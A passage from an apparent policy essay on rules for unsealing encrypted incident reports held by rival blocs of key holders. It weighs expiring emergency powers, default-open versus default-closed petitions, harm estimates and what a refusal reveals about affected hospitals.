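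Permission to open future reports can expire. The holders could give an emergency panel its powers for one year at a time and return to the ordinary threshold if they didn't renew them. If the holders create a new key each month, as suggested earlier, they can enforce this limit cryptographically by giving the panel shares of new keys only while its mandate lasts. After that, the panel could still open reports from the months it had covered, but none sealed later. A government nervous about the panel might accept a one-year trial on these terms.

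However, each renewal gives a bloc that is content with the baseline another chance to demand something in return for agreeing to anything else. The choice of baseline therefore affects how the parties bargain, even if the baseline never takes effect.

### Open or closed by default

The holders also need a rule for a petition that reaches its deadline without a decision. A default-closed rule keeps the report sealed, and a default-open rule unseals it.

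Default-closed needs no extra technology, but default-open needs a second route to the key, which the depositor must build into the report. If that route is a calendar date, nobody can cancel it. Even if all five holders agreed in the final week that the report was still too dangerous to read, drand would publish the signature. A committee that signs to confirm an event can withhold its signature, so default-open would be safer with a committee than with a date.

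The default also determines which bloc needs the other's cooperation. If reports stay closed by default, bloc B must persuade or pay bloc A to open them. If they open by default, bloc A must persuade bloc B to withdraw its petition, and bloc B could file weak petitions just to be paid for withdrawing them. Opening by default would also discourage deposits, as does anything that makes reports easier to open.

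A rough calculation supports the earlier suggestion of different defaults for the two layers. Suppose a deadlocked petition has a 5% chance of being right, and opening the right report would prevent 100 units of harm. Opening a layer by default would then prevent 5 units on average. If opening the response layer does 2 units of harm, the net gain is 3. If opening the technical layer does 50, the net loss is 45.

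The reason for the deadlock also matters. If three holders have read B1's evidence and given reasons for refusing, the petition is probably weaker than B1 believes, but nothing can be inferred about the evidence if they didn't answer. A sensible rule would open the response layer by default after silence or loss, and keep it closed after enough reasoned refusals. The signed receipts and replies suggested earlier would provide the record this rule needs. Bloc A could still protect its reports by refusing every petition, but it would have to give reasons each time, and the neutral holders could see how often it repeated them.

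### Using a report that stays shut

If the deadline passes and Monday's report is still sealed, B1's remaining options all require the depositor's help. B1 can call the contact on the outer notice. Bloc A refused to open the file, but it may still send containment advice because it can choose what to leave out. B1 can then check that advice against the commitments in Monday's deposit. It could also ask the depositor for a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed list of affected systems includes, or omits, one of B1's hospitals.

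How much B1 can infer from a refusal by bloc A depends on how often bloc A refuses other requests. Suppose B1 thinks there is a 20% chance that the report concerns its hospitals, and that bloc A would refuse 95% of the time if it did. If bloc A also refuses 80% of requests about unrelated reports, its refusal raises B1's estimate only to 23%. If it refuses just 20% of those requests, its refusal raises the estimate to 54%. A government that usually cooperates therefore reveals more when it refuses, which gives it a small incentive to refuse every request.

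Meanwhile, B1 can defend its hospitals with what it already has. It can send the traces it found to other countries, ask whether they have seen the same traffic, and disconnect the systems it can't clean. It should do this on Thursday, before it knows how the vote will go.

The sealed file may still be useful months later. If a court obtains the developer's logs, investigators can check them against the fingerprints in the deposit. New evidence might also persuade A1. Both blocs should therefore agree in advance that holders won't destroy a month's key while a petition about any report from that month is unresolved. Otherwise a bloc could keep refusing until the key is destroyed and nobody can decrypt the file.
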